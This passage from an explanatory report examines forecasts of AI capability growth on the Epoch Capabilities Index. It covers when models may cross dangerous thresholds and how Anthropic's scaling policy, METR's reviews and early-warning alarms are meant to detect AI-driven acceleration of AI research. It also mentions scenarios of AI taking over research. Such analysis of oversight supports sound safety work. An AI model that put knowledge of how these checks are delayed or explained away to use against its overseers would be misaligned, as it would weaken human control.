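| Growth in training compute per year | ECI points a year if algorithms keep their pace | ECI points a year if algorithms slow down with compute |
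|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 13 | 13 |
| 2.5× | 11 | 8 |
| 1.5× | 9 | 4 |
| No growth | 7 | 0 |

If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales do now, ability would rise 18% more slowly in one case and 39% more slowly in the other. Scale-dependent algorithms become more valuable only as training runs grow, which is a reason to expect a result closer to the right-hand column. The gains from better data may depend less on scale.

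The right-hand column is also based on the assumption that researchers' time never limits progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their equation, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing by 1.6 times a year. Coding agents could increase the supply of research labour much faster, and algorithms might then keep improving quickly even with little extra compute.

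## From a slope to the date of a dangerous threshold

A dangerous threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says that extra safeguards are needed. If someone can place that level on the ability scale, estimating when models will reach it takes one division:

waiting time = (threshold score − current score) / slope

When a threshold is close, the slope matters less than the current score and the threshold score. The threshold score is by far the hardest of the three to find.

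### One threshold, six dates

This example uses a threshold of 180 ECI points, an arbitrary number at which nothing in particular is known to happen. In mid-November 2026, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was at 168 and the record was 174. The table uses the slope for non-reasoning models (6 points a year), the slope for reasoning models (14 points a year), and 1.5 times the reasoning slope (21 points a year), which is about how fast Anthropic's public scores rose in the year to June 2026.

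| Slope (points a year) | Starting from the line (168) | Starting from the record (174) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 months (November 2028) | 12 months (November 2027) |
| 14 | 10 months (September 2027) | 5 months (April 2027) |
| 21 | 7 months (June 2027) | 3 months (February 2027) |

Changing the slope from 6 to 21 points a year moves the date the most, by 17 months if the projection starts from the line or 9 months if it starts from the record. But few people expect the best models to go back to 6 points a year. Between 14 and 21 points a year, the slope moves the date by only two to three months, while the choice of starting point moves it by three to five.

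Starting the forecast from the record score assumes that Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line will last, while starting from the line assumes that the lead was luck and that later models will fall back, as they did after o1. If half of the lead is real, the starting score is 171, and at 14 points a year the forecast reaches the threshold in July 2027.

At 14 points a year, a one-point error in either the threshold or the starting score shifts the date by 26 days. If the true threshold could be anywhere from 170 to 190, the line reaches it between January 2027 and June 2028, and the record-holder may have passed it already. This 17-month range is as large as the effect of more than tripling the slope.

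If the errors are independent and fairly small, they combine roughly like this:

(error in wait / wait)² ≈ (error in gap / gap)² + (error in slope / slope)²

Suppose the starting score is 12 points below the threshold and the slope is 14 points a year. If the starting score is uncertain by 3 points and the threshold by 5, the gap between them is uncertain by about 6 points, or half its size. If the slope is uncertain by 2 points a year, that is a seventh of its value. The estimated wait is then 10 months, give or take 5, and knowing the slope exactly would barely narrow that range.

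Epoch AI's published prediction band ends on 1 January 2027, when it runs from 166.2 to 176.4. If its edges keep rising at their December 2026 rate, the top edge will reach a threshold of 180 in March 2027 and the bottom edge will reach it in January 2028. The predicted date therefore spans ten months, even assuming that the threshold is known exactly and the trend doesn't change.

For distant thresholds, a changing pace matters much more. If the slope s grows at a steady exponential rate g, the formula becomes

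waiting time = ln(1 + g × gap / s) / g

If the pace starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year (g = 0.69), a 12-point gap closes in 8 months, compared with 10 at a constant pace, and a 50-point gap closes in 1.8 years, compared with 3.6. This is why Cotra, who thinks AI's help with research could compound, gets such early dates for the most extreme abilities. The naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Slower growth in training compute would delay these dates but, like acceleration, would have little time to affect a threshold a few months away.

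All these dates are for public scores. A company's internal models can cross a threshold earlier, and the people using them will usually know first.

### Turning points into hours of work

Since nobody has a feel for what 180 points means, forecasters often convert ability into METR's time horizon, usually at 50% success. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both numbers, used about 60% of them to fit a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the rest. The result, with C in Rosetta units, was

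time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Two benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten models, and a close fit is easy to get with so few.

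In ECI points the same formula is roughly

time horizon in minutes = 8.2 × 2^((ECI − 130) / 4.5)

so the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points. METR's own measurements show how well the conversion has held up:

| Model | Rosetta units | Formula (minutes) | METR's measurement (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.65 | 181 | about 290 |
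| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.86 | 390 | about 720 |

The two newest models, whose units are converted from their ECI scores, did much better on METR's tasks than the formula predicts. Claude models may be strong at software, or the relationship may have steepened since 2025. METR also changed its tasks during this time. The errors are smaller than they look when converted to dates. Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.8 times the predicted one, a difference that corresponds to about 4 ECI points, or a little over three months.

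The formula is much less reliable far beyond the data. It was fitted to models scoring up to about 2.65 units, but Ho and colleagues used it at around 4.4. If the true coefficient is 10% lower than 3.69 and the line still passes through the middle of the data, at about 2.2 units, the predicted horizon at 4.4 units falls by more than half.

### Seventeen weeks, or seventy

Ho and colleagues forecast an ability of about 4.4 units in October 2028 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The number of hours counted as a week makes a big difference. At 4.4 units, the formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours. A horizon of 17 weeks requires an ability of about 4.5 with 168-hour weeks and 4.1 with 40-hour weeks, so only the 168-hour week gives an ability close to the forecast.

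The forecast of 17 weeks therefore seems to use calendar weeks of 168 hours. METR's horizons count working time, so for a person who works 40 hours a week, the forecast is about 70 weeks of work, with an interval from 11 to 126. A reader who took "17 weeks" to mean working weeks would underestimate the forecast by a factor of four.

A factor of four in task length is only two doublings, though. At 0.55 units a year, the trend reaches 17 working weeks about eight and a half months before it reaches 17 calendar weeks. In every forecast in this unit, a modest difference in date can mean a huge difference in task length.

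### Extrapolations in 2026

Under the 2025 formula, Epoch's reasoning slope of 14 points a year implies that time horizons grow about ninefold a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates nearly the same growth, tenfold a year, from METR's data without using the ECI. At that pace, it projects horizons of about six months by early 2028. Six months of work is roughly 1,000 hours, which converts to an ECI score of 187, and Epoch's line reaches that score in March 2028. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but both forecasts extend recent trends in many of the same models.

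*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that six-month horizons would probably be enough for AI companies to speed up their own research about twofold, after which progress would accelerate further. But METR judged that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, when the public record was 169. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than that, and METR's judgement is uncertain. Even so, the doubling seems to have come more than a year earlier than forecast. The forecast probably overestimated the ability level needed for a doubling, and the slope did not cause the error.

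Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI progress, has also used ECI scores to extend METR's chart. This is useful partly because the ECI still separates models whose horizons are too long for METR's tasks to measure. But according to a discussion in Todd's newsletter, horizons have to become infinite once AI can do tasks that no human can do. That would happen at a finite ECI score, so no formula of the kind above can hold at every score.

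Another of Todd's forecasts, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's internal data on research automation instead of ability scores. In this forecast, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Research automation is closer to the danger in question than a general score is, but outsiders are less able to check the data.

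### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on the length of tasks that AI completes inside their companies. Naam converted the ECI scores of the same models into time horizons at 80% success, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

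For the best model on 1 September 2026, Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). AI 2027, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, does even worse in the model-matched comparison, with ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark builders choose tasks a computer can grade, which are tidier than real work. That fits Epoch's finding that none of the best models met the standard for an employee on its own office tasks.

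A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 23 ECI points. If the gap stays constant, every threshold defined by real work arrives about 19 months later than the converted scores imply. That is a serious correction, though smaller than "33 times" may sound. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either extrapolation implied. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, but this part of Naam's argument matters most for forecasts, because a growing gap would mean that the slope itself is wrong and the delay could become much longer.

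Naam lists three objections from critics: that the ECI may not be the right measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. A lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the main result, because Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's models with their own scores. The objection does limit how far the result applies to Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. The ECI objection has some merit, because the conversion is extrapolated well beyond the models it was fitted to. However, its estimates for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were too low, which would make the true gap wider.

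Impossible tasks could make a model's 80% horizon look much shorter than it is. Suppose no one can do 15% of the tasks, perhaps because the request is muddled or the data are missing. A model must then complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On a logistic curve, 94% success (odds of 16 to 1) is twice as far from the 50% point as 80% success (odds of 4 to 1). If a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, it would now appear to be a twenty-fifth, or five times shorter.

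If 19% of tasks are impossible, the same calculation shortens the horizon 32-fold, which is nearly the whole gap with OpenAI. At 20%, the model has no 80% horizon. So the ratio of 33 could reflect much weaker models, a modest share of impossible tasks, or a combination of the two. Success rates on very short tasks would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that fails a fifth of its one-minute tasks is probably failing for reasons other than task length. A comparison at 50% success would also be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

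### Where people fall on the scale

Human skill is another way to give the scores a meaning. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the 2025 paper's data as if they were AI models, using human results that other researchers had published. The fit then gave each group an ability:

| Group | Rosetta units | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
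| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet at the time of the analysis |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The units differ slightly from the paper's because the Lab used a different set of scores. GPT-5 has 2.81 units here and 2.65 in the paper. Measured from GPT-5, the committee level is about 154 ECI points, which GPT-5.2 Pro passed in December 2025, and the top-performer level is about 191.

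The Lab's 95% interval for the top-performer date is May 2027 to March 2028. Reaching that level from GPT-5 by October 2027 requires a gain of about 0.8 units a year, well above the paper's 0.55. Epoch's reasoning line reaches 191 in mid-2028, after the interval ends.

These levels are much less certain than the models' scores. Most groups have only two to four results. The top-performer level appears to be based on a leading player's 90% on GeoBench, the photo-location test, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's 90% on the MATH benchmark. The medallist's result covers all of MATH, but the Lab used it only for the hardest level. Experts also worked under very different conditions. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath combines all the problems solved by teams totalling 40 people, who had four and a half hours and internet access.

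The order of the groups also depends on leaving some tests out. The Lab dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This is because the experts had mostly taken hard science tests, while average people had taken the common-sense ones, and the fit gives a test a high difficulty if AI models do badly on it.

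A commenter on the Lab's post objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so the labels are too strong. The Lab replied that experts had taken these tests and done worse than the models, but agreed that this doesn't mean a model can replace them. Both points seem right. "Expert level" would be an imprecise threshold for a safety rule, because a single expert and a top performer are 47 points apart, or more than three years of progress at 14 points a year.

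### One danger at a time

The trend in a general index helps estimate when AI will reach a given level of general ability. Estimating when AI could pose a danger through cyberattacks or biological weapons requires knowing how fast those particular skills are rising, and a sharp rise in one of them may not show in the average. Epoch AI's subject scores for mathematics and coding are a step in this direction. Coding is related to cyberattacks, but writing software and breaking into it are different skills, and neither score is much help in tracking skills in biology.

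Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Model 2, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that the company had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress, but much stronger at research tasks. The index therefore understated progress toward automated AI research.

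A separate slope for each danger would fix this only if there were enough tests. Scoring cyberattack or biology skill requires testing many models on many overlapping benchmarks for that skill. The slopes would also be in different units, so it would be fairer to compare how many months each skill is ahead of or behind its own earlier trend.

Naam's correction probably applies unevenly too. A model attacking a computer system can check whether it got in and retry until it does, much as it would on a benchmark. Work in a biology laboratory is slower and messier. The 19-month delay might therefore be too long for cyberattacks and too short for biological threats.

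### When the pace is the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets out the company's safety commitments and defines its threshold for automated AI research by the speed of progress rather than a level of ability. As Cotra summarizes the rule, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall ability to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the earlier wording about doubling unclear.

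The threshold is therefore a ratio of 2, and the slope of Anthropic's index is one of the main signs the company looks at. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company measures a speed-up by dividing the later slope of its fitted trend by the earlier one. If the earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, the later one has to reach about 27. METR's main estimate of the ratio, 1.9, corresponds to about 26. A handful of models isn't enough to distinguish 26 from 27, so the index alone can't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold.

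The ratio also depends heavily on the old pace. Brinsa reports that METR noted a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025, and a low baseline makes the later rise look bigger. The rule partly guards against this by using the "fastest sustained rate" for comparison. If Anthropic's best sustained pace had been 16 points a year, a current pace of 26 would give a ratio of 1.6.

A speed also depends on the units of the ability scale. A different but equally reasonable scale could change the 1.9 to 1.4 or 2.5, but it wouldn't change which models have passed a given level.

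### How reviewers judged the rule in practice

The slope became important partly because other evidence was weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. METR asked for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

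In August, Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than before, that it had not met the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought it would have been more informative to call the speed-up roughly two than less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

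Estimates of the speed-up changed quickly that autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The wording of the rule supports this reading, because AI only has to be a plausible cause and METR thought it was the main one.

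Anthropic agreed within days, though on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model while the prospectus describes the direction of the company's research.

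Anthropic can base a rule on what it expects from a model it hasn't trained yet, but the rule is then hard to check, because nobody outside the company can test that expectation the way they could refit a published slope. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that redactions had made METR's work harder to verify. He also wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

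### False alarms and late detection

Waiting for better data is the obvious response to a ratio this uncertain, and it is expensive. Suppose a company's pace suddenly doubles from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year, and that its new models scatter around the trend by about 1.2 points, as Epoch's record-setters do. If the models come out at even intervals and the old pace is known exactly, the estimated ratio should usually fall within these ranges:

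| Time since the speed-up | New models | 95% range for the estimated ratio | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 6 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 12 |
| 12 months | 8 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 24 |

After three months, a real doubling of the pace can look like no change. After a year, the doubling is fairly clear, but by then the company has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace. In real data, the change would be harder to detect, because the old pace is uncertain and analysts can reasonably disagree about which models to include.

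Acting early means accepting false alarms, and the method that Ho and colleagues tested raised one in 38% of simulations with no speed-up. Whether that is tolerable depends on what each mistake costs. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and L is the extra cost of missing a real speed-up until later, acting is worthwhile when

probability of a real speed-up > F / (F + L)

An alarm raises the probability to 72% for someone who started at even odds, and acting then makes sense unless a false alarm does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a late detection. Someone who started at 10% ends up at only 23%, and should act only if a late detection does at least 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

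The company largely controls F, because F depends on what the alarm sets off. If the alarm stops all training, F is huge, and the company will be tempted to explain away a ratio of 1.9. If the alarm instead triggers outside review, more frequent measurements and tighter security, a false alarm wastes some money and staff time, and a threshold well below 2 would be easy to justify. More drastic steps could wait for a second kind of evidence, such as internal training metrics or controlled tests of how much AI helps researchers.

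Earlier data would reduce both kinds of mistake. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access, which can be well before a public release, and sometimes there is no public release. With these dates and the models' scores, reviewers could fit the slope months sooner than with public data. Anthropic gave METR this data for an eleven-week assessment, but reviewers would need it continuously for an alarm to work.
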